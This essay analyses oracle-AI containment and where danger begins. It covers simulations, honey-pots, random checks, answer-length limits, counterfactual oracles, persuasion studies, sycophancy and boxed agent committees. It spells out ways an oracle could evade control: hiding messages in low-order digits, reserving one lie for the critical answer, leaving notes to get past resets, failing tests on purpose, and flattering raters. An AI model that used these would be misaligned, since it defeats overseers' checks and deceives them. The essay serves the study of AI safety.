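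Whether an oracle could see through a simulated world depends much more on its ability. It may need very little to notice that it is running on a simulated computer, since ordinary programs have done so, but it wouldn't learn much from that. If its keepers had used several layers of simulation, it would also have to work out whether the next layer up was the real world or another simulation. People have wondered for centuries whether their own world is an illusion, and nobody has found a way to settle it, so human-level intelligence doesn't seem to be enough to see through a well-made one.

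The oracle receives questions from outside, which gives it a clue that people lack. If the questions are all about turbulence, they reveal little, and even an oracle somewhat more intelligent than its keepers might not see through the layers. The argument that it would see through them depends on the oracle being able to infer far more from a small clue than a person could.

Armstrong ranks resetting the oracle after each run above simulated worlds, because resetting stops certain long-term plans from emerging. A program too simple to plan doesn't pose this danger. An oracle that can plan could get around the reset by leaving itself notes, as people with severe memory loss do. This requires roughly human ability, a way to hide the notes in its answers, and keepers who show each new run the earlier answers.

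### Traps and random checks

A honey-pot tests an AI by putting a forbidden prize within its reach. Armstrong expected a superintelligence to recognise the trap. He compared the prize to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which is a worthwhile test only while Adam and Eve are dumb.

The argument that an oracle could recognise a honey-pot depends on the gap in ability between the oracle and the people who design the trap, so a human-level oracle should be about evenly matched with them. But an oracle that suspects any prize could be a trap may not need to tell which ones are. It can leave them all alone until it sees one worth the risk. A cautious human thief could do the same, so honey-pots might fail long before oracles become superintelligent. They can also mislead when the oracle is weak, because it might ignore the prize only through failing to notice it.

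Armstrong's random check, on questions that people could answer themselves, works differently. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all the answers is wrong. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct is then

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so 1,000 correct answers give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a simpler version of the same rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication hasn't happened in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. They wanted to remind surgeons who reported no deaths that the risk was still not zero.

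Armstrong says the check gives a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness however many questions people ask. That is true of the error rate, but at a given rate, the number of wrong answers grows with the number of questions. An error rate of 0.3% would mean 300 false answers among 100,000. The table below shows how likely a check of 1,000 answers is to find at least one false answer.

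| False answers among 100,000 | Chance that the check finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 69 | about 50% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 300 | about 95% |

A single false answer therefore has a 99% chance of going undetected. The keepers would have to check 50,000 answers to have even a 50% chance of catching it, and the oracle would then save them only half the work.

The oracle's intelligence affects how much damage one false answer can do. A weak oracle's mistakes may occur in any answer, and most will probably concern something unimportant. An oracle that wants to do harm and understands how people will use its answers can save its one lie for the answer that matters most. An embezzling accountant does much the same, so this requires a motive but only human-level ability.

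Superhuman ability matters more once people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves. Nobody can check those answers by working them out independently, and a good record on easier questions doesn't show that the oracle is honest about harder ones. An oracle at or below human level would give fewer such answers, although a fast one could still produce more answers than anyone had time to check.

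### Steering events through short answers

Restricting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow any attempt at persuasion. Armstrong warns that the restriction would not stop the oracle from manipulating people through the content of its answers and steering human development.

Suppose a government asks the oracle twenty yes-or-no questions a year about which research to fund. The oracle can give just over a million different sequences of answers, and some of them might lead to a future that it prefers. To pick such a sequence, it would have to predict how ministers, laboratories and markets would react to each answer and to one another. People are bad at this even when they can say whatever they like, so a human-level oracle would probably achieve very little this way.

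Each lie also adds to the risk that a random check will expose the oracle. If it could achieve its goal with one false answer in 100,000, it would almost certainly succeed unnoticed, but if it needed 300, it would almost certainly fail. Greater foresight reduces the number of lies needed. The oracle could also wait for questions where both answers were defensible and choose the one that served its goal, which no check would catch. Either way, deliberate steering over many years needs an oracle far better at forecasting than we are.

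An answer can also change events without any plan behind it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a very basic neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, a company made its normal profit. When people saw it, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a normal profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6.

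Now suppose that developers trained the network on the profits that followed its published predictions. It would keep adjusting until its predictions came true. If the normal profit is *b* and the prediction is *x*, this happens when

*x* = 0.7*b* + 0.6*x*, so *x* = 1.75*b*.

The network would end up predicting a profit of 10.5 for the company that would otherwise have made 6, and the company would make 10.5. This would raise the profit by three quarters, even though the network has no goal of raising it and no concept of a company. The numbers are invented, but the effect requires only that people act on predictions.

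Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a way to remove the incentive to influence events, which they call the counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real result, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer.

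The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. If the penalty is the square of the error, its best strategy is to report the value it expects in a world where its answer stays hidden. The argument holds however intelligent the oracle is, as long as it can't tamper with the machine that scores it.

But the prediction may be wrong if people read it. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero when its answers stayed hidden, but not when people saw them. The design also works only for questions that the machine can score without human help. To find out whether a treatment works, for example, doctors must test it when the answer is hidden.

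### Hidden messages and matching lies

The more an oracle can say, the more chances it has to pass on a secret message. Armstrong's example is an oracle that states a probability to three significant figures. Someone who asks about the chance of rain hardly cares whether the answer is 37.2% or 37.4%, so the oracle could use the last digit to encode part of a message. That digit can carry about 3.3 bits, so a hundred such estimates could carry about 41 characters of text. Random checks would help little, since every estimate would be accurate enough to pass.

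Spies of ordinary intelligence use codes like this, so hiding a message takes about human-level ability, along with a motive and a reader who knows the code. Lampson's payroll program needed no intelligence because its programmer had designed the code and would read the message. An oracle that devised its own code would have to find an accomplice, or rely on a later copy of itself to guess how it had been thinking.

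Hiding a flaw in a useful invention, which Armstrong also worries about, is harder. Human programmers have hidden flaws in ordinary software, but inspectors who could have written the program themselves have a fair chance of finding them. A machine would probably have to understand the technology better than the experts do to hide a flaw that none of them could find.

Armstrong also suggests that keepers put the same question to several slightly different oracles, prevent them from communicating, and compare their answers. A lie would then succeed only if all the oracles happened to choose the same one. If three oracles each chose at random from fifty equally plausible lies, the chance of all three matching would be 1 in 2,500.

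But some lies are more obvious choices than others. When a minister asks whether a ten-year project will succeed, any adult can guess which false answer would please the minister. If each of the three oracles has an 80% chance of choosing that answer, all three will choose it about 51% of the time. They don't need to conspire or be especially intelligent. Three simple programs might agree just because the same people had rewarded them for the same kind of answer.

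Comparing answers from several oracles also works badly when the answers are short. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so three oracles that all lie will always agree. Keepers who allow only "yes" or "no" to reduce the risk of persuasion therefore lose most of the benefit of asking several oracles.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a more deliberate kind of cooperation. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is safe alone, but together they could form a dangerous message. The oracles could coordinate only if each could predict the other's half, which would be easiest for copies of the same system. A ten-bit message probably couldn't free an oracle, so the example is more worrying for longer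 messages. The solution is to check and reward the first oracle's answer before asking the second.

### Rules and rewards

Rules can fail even if the machine isn't clever. Armstrong points out that programmers know many examples of code that caused trouble by running exactly as written. Even "stay in the box" is hard to define, because the rule should allow the oracle's waste heat to reach the outside world but forbid the oracle from building a laser and firing it at something. A program with no goals could still follow the written rule and break the intended one.

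Another of his examples needs much more ability, because the oracle would have to do original work at the frontier of physics. It might discover a new theory in which electrons don't exist, and conclude that rules about electrons are meaningless.

Armstrong also suggests making the oracle discount future rewards steeply, so that it doesn't plan too far ahead. Suppose a reward loses half its value for every hour of delay. After a day, it would be worth about one seventeen-millionth as much, so an escape that took a week would hardly be worth attempting. But an oracle that could escape in ten minutes would lose only about 11% of the reward to the delay. The method therefore gets weaker as the oracle gets faster or more persuasive. It also requires the oracle to measure time as we do, and Armstrong warns that an oracle able to redefine its own clock would be a security risk.

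Training by human feedback raises problems at a much lower level of ability. Armstrong expects an oracle to build a detailed model of its raters, which would take considerable ability, but a program can start to benefit from pleasing people long before it has such a model.

Suppose people rate a program's answers to a hundred questions. On sixty, they can tell whether the answer is right. On the other forty, they can't, and they approve of answers that match their own opinions, half of which are wrong. A program that is always right earns approval on eighty questions. A program that is right on the sixty and agrees with the raters on the other forty earns approval on all hundred. Training will favour the second program, which only has to detect which kinds of answer score well and needs no concept of a person or a lie.

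Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote in 2017 that "in some sense, very weak manipulative Oracles exist today". They meant programs that select news stories reinforcing what readers already think. The qualifier "in some sense" is sensible because such a program doesn't intend to manipulate anybody, but its readers may still end up with a distorted view of the world.

Armstrong also sees an advantage in learning from feedback. An oracle that understood what people meant would follow the intent of their restrictions, not just the wording. But that requires a good understanding of human concepts, and by the argument from AI-completeness, a system with that understanding might already be powerful, whereas flattering people takes much less ability.

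### Harm from an obedient oracle

An oracle could work as its makers intended and still be dangerous because of who owns it. In discussing how rival groups might agree on a safe oracle, Armstrong says colloquially that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi doesn't matter for one. He means this as an advantage, but it also implies that a safe oracle would work as well for Hitler as for Gandhi. *Superintelligence 15* records Bostrom's similar point in 2014 that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended.

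Misuse doesn't require a superintelligence. A dictator usually depends on many people to read letters, sort files and identify opponents, and some of them may refuse or leak what they know. A mediocre oracle could replace thousands of them just by answering whether the writer of each letter opposed the government. It would make mistakes, but a dictator might not care. A more intelligent oracle would make things worse, because it could devise strategies that the dictator's advisers would never have thought of, which might let a much smaller group seize power.

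Restricting an oracle to short answers limits what it can slip past its keepers, but gives little protection against a determined owner who can keep asking questions. Someone who wanted a forbidden document of 1,000 characters could ask whether its first bit was a 1, then the second, and so on. That would take 8,000 questions, or a little over thirteen hours at ten questions a minute.

Clay Farris Naff, a science and religion writer who commented on *Superintelligence 15*, thought this problem was a reason to prefer an AI that could refuse a genocidal command to an oracle. But such an AI would need values of its own, and the groups that could agree on a safe oracle would disagree about what this AI should refuse.

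Honest answers to well-meaning people can also do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information might be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Even public information can be hazardous, because an attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm, and drawing attention to the most effective ones makes the search easier.

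These hazards require different levels of ability. An oracle would have to be a very good biologist to design a new pathogen, but an ordinary search program could pick out the most dangerous papers already in print. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to achieve it, so even a single bit, such as a truthful "yes" when asked whether a weapon would work, could be hazardous. Refusing to answer might not help, because, as he also observes, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

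Operators can be careless or in a hurry, whatever they are operating. If each answer takes a day to check, 1,000 answers would take one person about four years. A project racing a rival might check only 100. If all of those were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%, or 3,000 false answers in 100,000. Operators who have seen nothing go wrong for years may stop checking.

People can lose large sums by trusting a weak answerer. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 15* estimated that failures of automated trading systems had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that bankers who used unsuitable mathematical models of risk may have lost hundreds of billions in the global financial crisis. These are rough figures from a forum discussion. A risk model is a kind of narrow oracle, since it answers questions about how much a bank might lose, but it has no intelligence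 or motives.

People can also come to depend on an oracle so much that they dare not turn it off. This could happen without any scheming by the oracle, just as banks would find it very hard to do without their payment software.

Even careful, well-meaning operators have to decide what they want from an answer. Suppose a health minister asks whether a new drug is safe. "Yes" might be accurate for nearly everyone, even if the drug would kill one patient in 50,000. A full account of the drug's effects on every kind of patient would be more accurate, but too long for the minister to read. *Superintelligence 15* raises the same problem for an AI that describes a plan's results before carrying it out. The AI must leave out most details, so it can warn people about one only if it already suspects that they would object to it.

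A more intelligent oracle might be better at guessing what the minister cared about, but it would also have more information that it had to leave out. The problem exists at every level of ability and doesn't depend on an intent to mislead.

### Do weaker systems pose little threat?

The table below shows whether each argument applies to oracles of different abilities and whether the oracle needs a motive.

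| Argument | Below human level | At human level | Well above human level | Motive needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle sees through a well-made simulated world | No | Unlikely | Yes | Only to exploit it |
| It avoids a tempting trap because it suspects a test | Unlikely | Often | Almost always | Yes |
| It steers history on purpose through yes/no answers | No | Hardly | Possibly | Yes |
| It hides messages in its answers | If someone else designs the code | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the oracle or its designer |
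| Several oracles choose the same pleasing falsehood | Yes, after similar training | Yes | Yes | A reward is enough |
| It learns to influence the people who reward it | Yes, crudely | Yes | Yes, with great skill | A reward is enough |
| One harmful falsehood gets past random checks | By accident | By accident or on purpose | By accident or on purpose | Only for a deliberate lie |
| A prediction changes what it predicts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
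| Owners use its answers to seize power | Yes, with many helpers | Yes | Yes, with fewer helpers | No |
| True answers are dangerous to know | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operators are careless or rushed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An accurate, understandable answer is hard to define | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that systems below human level were "unlikely to pose much of a threat". This is plausible if the threat is that the oracle itself will take over, because a weak system lacks the abilities that would help it most, such as long-range forecasting and recognizing that it is in a simulation. There could be exceptions, since a system that was weak overall might still be unusually good at persuasion.

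The claim has no support for misuse, error and learned flattery. The arguments about these apply below human level, and the authors don't show that the resulting harm would be small. A "yes" in the table doesn't show that the harm would be large either, since its size depends partly on how many people use the system. If a medical oracle made one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 answers, a village doctor might never see one, but a service that gave a million answers a day would make a hundred.

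Weak systems can also be worse than strong ones in some respects, so preparing for a superintelligence doesn't necessarily prepare us for weaker systems. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed an arbitrarily superintelligent oracle, arguing that a solution to the hardest case also gives assurance in easier ones. This is a good argument about manipulation, because a box that would hold a strong oracle would also hold a weaker one, but it doesn't apply to mistakes. A counterfactual oracle has an incentive to be accurate, but a weak one may still give inaccurate answers that harm the people who act on them.

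The authors' best reply is that they were writing about existential risk, and flattery and everyday mistakes can do a lot of damage without being existential risks. The introduction to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also suggests that they had a narrower kind of threat in mind. Armstrong mentions selfish or destructive owners and dangerous answers, then asks whether oracles "themselves pose a risk". If the longer paper uses "threat" in the same way, its remark about weaker systems concerns only what such a system might do on its own initiative, and is probably right about that.

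The reply works less well for misuse. A dictatorship that lasted indefinitely could destroy most of humanity's potential, and Armstrong's bibliography includes the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat". A lethal pathogen could also be an existential risk, whether it was designed by a superintelligence or by a narrow program limited to biology. The authors could still argue that a weak oracle would rarely give its owners anything decisive that they couldn't get from human experts. Whether that is true would depend on how many experts the owners already had and how many would help.

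## Evidence since 2012 on where the danger begins

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom put the start of the danger at roughly human level, but in 2012 nobody had a machine to test that on. Containment research over the next decade was mostly theoretical too. Language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of it, only later became good enough that ordinary people consulted them about almost anything.

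### Later theories of containment

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock and colleagues expected careful developers to test a general AI before using it. They warned that testing might be unsafe if the system had "human-level or greater intelligence", because it might tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. The 2012 analysis also put the start of the danger at this level. But a warning about strong systems doesn't imply that weaker ones are safe to test.

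In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat containers as tools for testing programs at all levels of intelligence. Developers would keep a system in one while they checked whether it had learned what people value and would let them correct its mistakes. A system with both properties would no longer need a container.

They also searched a public database of security flaws for the main sandboxes, which are programs that isolate other programs. In every sandbox they checked, people had found critical flaws within the previous two years. They thought developers could probably fix all the flaws that a human could easily find, but saw no reason to expect the repaired sandbox to contain a machine smarter than humans. On this evidence, a software box is already unreliable against a good human hacker and becomes less reliable as the attacker's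 intelligence increases. The important question is how quickly its reliability falls, and they left future researchers to estimate which flaws an AI could find at each level of intelligence.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, reached a much stronger conclusion from the theory of computation. They imagine a perfect checker, which takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people. Their proof that no such checker can exist goes as follows:

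1. Take any program *T* and build a new one, which runs *T* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
2. The new program harms people exactly when *T* finishes.
3. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do that, so the checker is impossible.

For example, suppose a program searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to some unproved conjecture and launches a missile if it finds one. To know whether the program is harmful, the checker would have to know whether the conjecture is true.

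The proof assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program that any computer can run, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one way to harm people. None of these assumptions requires intelligence. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. The argument would apply equally to an unintelligent program connected to a missile launcher, so it can't show where on the scale of intelligence the danger begins.

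The proof also sets a demanding standard for containment, under which the keepers must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it wouldn't. It doesn't rule out a cautious keeper who stops every harmful program and many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods remain possible, with an error rate that could be very small but not zero. The proof doesn't affect a limit on the length of an oracle's answers either, because such a limit works whatever program produces them.

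Their second lesson matters more for anyone who wants to confine only the machines above some threshold. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can tell from a program's code whether it is superintelligent. In practice, people estimate ability with tests, which can be useful without being infallible, but a machine could fail a test on purpose to look weak.

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, tries to estimate a safe level of capability. He compares a confined AI to a nuclear reactor, whose operators keep the reaction steady to prevent an explosion rather than trying to contain one. He suggests that an AI at around the level of "10 humans" working together might be useful and still unable to get out, and estimates that anything above 1,000 would break most defenses. He calls ten an intuitive bet, based on the number of people a boss typically controls in a small organization.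 That level is still well above the 2012 minimum. If he is right, people could confine many of the oracles that worried Armstrong and his co-authors.

Turchin adds that the dangerous level depends on a combination of skills, such as coding, knowledge of the world, and general problem-solving, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is more helpful than the number because it covers systems that could be dangerous without being equally good at everything.

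He also distinguishes global from local safety. In his view, an oracle with an IQ of 100 would be "globally safe" even if people ran it a billion times, because it couldn't take over the world if it tried. It might still be locally unsafe, as a self-driving car is when it crashes. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom probably meant something close to this when they dismissed less capable systems.

Turchin recommends rationing the use of stronger oracles. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of avoiding one is about 90% over 1,000 questions, 37% over 10,000, and below 1 in 20,000 over 100,000. A laboratory could reasonably accept this risk for a few important questions, but it would be intolerable in a service that the public used every day.

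His case for using many defenses at once depends on a similar calculation. If each of 30 measures fails 90% of the time, the chance they all fail is about 4%. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, but an AI that won over the person in charge of all 30 would defeat them together.

### What counts as a test of an oracle

Besides answering questions, many systems built on language models take actions such as running commands, sending emails and spending money. If one of them deletes a company's files, that shows that a machine with tools can do damage, which is why people proposed oracles. It doesn't show what the same machine could have done just by answering questions. Better evidence comes from what people believed or did after reading a model's answers.

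Language models also have no single place on Chalmers's scale, because one model may be better than any human at some tasks and worse than most adults at others. Calling a model AI or AI+ is therefore a poor guide to whether it could manipulate a gatekeeper into letting it out, which depends on its ability to persuade.

### Experiments on persuasion

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 900 people who debated social and political questions online. Each participant argued with either another person or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In some debates the opponent also received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the debate, which showed how far they had moved towards their opponent's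 side.

When GPT-4 had the personal facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The odds of greater agreement after the debate were about 81% higher than with a human (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the personal facts, the difference between GPT-4 and a human was not statistically significant.

These results support the view that a machine can argue as well as a person without being superintelligent. They also give some support to Armstrong's worry about what an oracle learns from its keepers. He was thinking of a superintelligence that could infer a great deal from the wording of a question, but a few facts from a form seem to have helped a much weaker system.

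The debates are weaker evidence about escape. The participants were strangers with nothing at stake, and nobody had told them that changing their minds might be disastrous. Persuading a gatekeeper to do something the job forbids is much harder than slightly shifting someone's rating on a scale of agreement. Yudkowsky's games did measure whether people would open the box, but there were only five games, and he played the AI himself. The debates involved far more people and a real machine, but they measured only changes in agreement.

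*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a larger study, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual generally made less difference. The weaker effect of tailoring is a reason not to rely too heavily on the advantage that GPT-4 got from personal facts.

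This is a problem for the claim that systems below human level pose little threat, because that claim relies on a system's general level as a guide to what it can do to people. If developers can make a model 50% more persuasive by training it to persuade, two systems of similar general ability may differ greatly in how well they could persuade a gatekeeper.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their statements less accurate. This is somewhat reassuring for an oracle's keepers, because Armstrong's random checks would probably catch an oracle that persuades by making many false claims.

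A public chatbot can influence events with far less persuasive skill than an oracle would need to escape. The oracle has to win over a particular person who is on guard against it. If a million people consult a chatbot about an election and it changes the minds of only one in every hundred, it has changed 10,000 minds. This effect doesn't depend on which people change their minds or on the chatbot having a goal.

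### Flattery learned from users

Armstrong had warned that an AI trained on human feedback would learn which responses make people reward it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought that the update's several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have made the model more sycophantic.

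This is good evidence that the feedback argument applies well below superintelligence. A reward that favored agreeable answers was enough, and the model didn't need a plan or an unusual understanding of people. It is only one case, and the explanation comes from the company responsible, but OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a fault in its own training.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting that it has learned to please them. The flattery was so obvious that the public noticed it within days, but a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

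None of this amounts to an existential threat, so someone who reads the 2012 dismissal in that narrow sense can still accept it.

### Language came before the rest

Machines came to understand language well enough to be widely useful without gaining every other human ability. The argument from AI-completeness had implied that a machine good at questions about human affairs would probably be good at everything else too. In 2023, GPT-4 could discuss a divorce, a hospital budget or a religious dispute with almost anybody. Three years passed before OpenAI (2026) announced what it called the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics.

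This evidence does not refute the formal version of the argument, because Yampolskiy's proof concerns a machine that can answer any question a human could, and GPT-4 was not such a machine. It does weaken the practical conclusion considerably. Language models, which knew something about nearly everything, filled the supposedly empty middle ground between a narrow expert and an oracle of human-level ability. The dismissal of weaker oracles most needed justifying for systems of this kind.

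The 2011–2012 analyses were more accurate about the direction of progress. The same broad approach that produced fluent chatbots later produced research mathematics, so a useful general oracle did turn out to be a step towards something stronger, although the two arrived separately.

Armstrong expected a machine that matched people socially to be ahead of them in technical work already. This is harder to judge, because the answer depends on which people the machine is compared with. GPT-4 argued about as well as the people it debated and probably knew more physics and programming than most of them, which fits his expectation. But it was far behind the best scientists at research, and the experiment didn't compare it with the best negotiators.

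### The Navier–Stokes problem

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom used an oracle skilled at the Navier–Stokes equations as their example of a narrow and therefore safer system. In September 2026, AI solved the most famous open problem about those equations, which was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving, and a vortex then spirals inward, stretching and speeding up, while the total energy stays finite.

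The agents that found the proof had tools for running code and reading a stored copy of the internet. But OpenAI says it kept them isolated and monitored throughout, and people received an answer to a question at the end. The arrangement was much closer to a boxed oracle than to an agent that sends emails.

The oracle in the 2012 example had a different job from solving the prize problem, so the 2026 result does not show that the example was wrong. An aircraft manufacturer wants to know the drag on a particular wing, which requires calculating good approximations. The prize problem requires a proof about an idealized fluid, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes has no immediate practical consequences. A program that calculates drag can still be entirely ignorant of people, and the 2026 result gives no reason to think it dangerous.

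The system that solved the prize problem was probably not narrow. OpenAI doesn't say outright whether the model was general or specialized, but it describes a new internal model with unprecedented results on its benchmarks, "including mathematics", which suggests mathematics was one of several strengths. The model was also good enough at language for thousands of copies to work together by messaging one another.

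In an earlier and clearer case, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI states that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. The result shows that a general system can do original work in a highly technical field, but it doesn't settle what kind of system solved Navier–Stokes, because that was a different model and a different problem.

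The claim that domain-limited oracles are "less of a risk" therefore stands, but fewer oracles may qualify than the example suggests. Asking a system about only one subject doesn't mean it lacks information about people. If a laboratory asks a general model only about turbulence, the model still contains whatever information about people it acquired in training.

### Checking an answer nobody could have found

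OpenAI's researchers could hardly have checked the Navier–Stokes answer by working it out themselves, since people had worked on the question for about 90 years. Instead, another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but they don't have to trust the machine that wrote the proof.

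This weakens one assumption behind the early protocols. Yampolskiy restricted people to questions that they could answer without the AI, and Armstrong's random checks also relied on such questions. In mathematics, people only need to be able to verify the answer, which may be far easier than finding it. Very cautious keepers could even leave the proof in the box and let out only the checker's one-bit verdict, which would tell them that the theorem was true but not why.

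Advice about people can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) explains that AI companies train their systems by trial and error on thousands of mathematics problems, a method that is hard to apply to subjects such as ethics, where right answers are difficult to define. People can reward a machine for being right when they can check its answers, but otherwise they may have to reward it for answers they like, which is how ChatGPT's flattery got worse.

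### A committee of copies

Armstrong had predicted that an AI could become formidable by being copied into a committee that no human group could out-think. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was made up of roughly 10,000 agents running at once on the same model. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Their combined working time would be about a century if all 10,000 had worked throughout, but some joined later.

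The prediction was good, but the committee was less harmonious than Armstrong imagined. OpenAI divided the agents into groups that could communicate only internally, and its researchers used another AI tool to collect the best ideas and pass them between groups. One of the researchers, Dan Roberts, compared the job to a bumblebee carrying pollen, The Straits Times reports. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. A boxed oracle could assemble such a committee only if its owners chose to pay for it.

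Turchin's unit is hard to apply to this group. Ten thousand agents would be ten times his danger level if each counted as a human, but they were copies of one model working on a proof. Nobody measured how many humans it would take to match them at persuading a guard.

The size of the effort also makes supervision difficult. Turchin hoped that keepers could catch an AI the moment it first thought of turning against them, before it had learned to hide such thoughts. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. At a typical three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to finish. Turchin expected another, narrower AI to do the reading, and at this scale there is no real alternative.

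Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also required controls that would keep working as an oracle became more intelligent. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, eight days before the agents found the proof, and was still training it when they did. The agents' effort lasted less than four days, and OpenAI switched them to an improved version of the model when one became available partway through. OpenAI says the same strict safeguards applied throughout, and nothing in its account suggests they failed. But anyone who wanted to retest the controls at each new level of ability would have had very little time.

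Competition also played a part. OpenAI started the project on 1 September because it had heard rumors that others had solved two of the prize problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, were working on closely related equations. When word of their progress reached OpenAI, the two felt they had to publish sooner than planned, and Buckmaster apologized for one of the resulting papers, calling it "AI slop". This supports the 2012 expectation that projects would race one another, but it doesn't show that anyone abandoned precautions to do so.

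Following Chalmers's advice to keep human writing away from a confined AI would have made this result harder to reach. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a breakdown from an infinite series of well-behaved layers. An AI that had never read any mathematics would have had to invent all of this itself. OpenAI's stored copy of the internet was a compromise of a kind Turchin had suggested, because it let the agents read without letting them act on live websites. It wouldn't have satisfied Chalmers, since it would still contain a great deal about human psychology.

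### Why AI++ remains untested

Even within mathematics, the Navier–Stokes result shows a much smaller gap between the agents and humans than the one between humans and mice that Chalmers had in mind. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already produced breakdowns in related equations, and the main remaining obstacle was doing so with a smooth force. The agents took a step that the best mathematicians had not managed, but those mathematicians could see what the step was and why it mattered, whereas a mouse cannot understand mathematical problems at all.

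Chalmers's claim that an AI++ would get out if it wanted to is therefore neither stronger nor weaker than it was in 2010. He expected confinement to work for a while on early systems, so it wouldn't count against him if no current chatbot ever talked its way out of a box. Most chatbots aren't confined in a box, and nobody can say with confidence whether any of them wants to get out of one.

Extrapolating from the persuasion studies can't settle the question either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that increasing a model's size made it less persuasive than special training did, which might mean that there is a limit to how far words can persuade anyone. If so, Chalmers would be wrong to assume that some message will always get the AI released. But their results come from models of limited ability arguing about politics, and a much better persuader might find approaches that none of those models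 tried. Testing this would require letting an AI++ talk to people, which Chalmers wanted to avoid.
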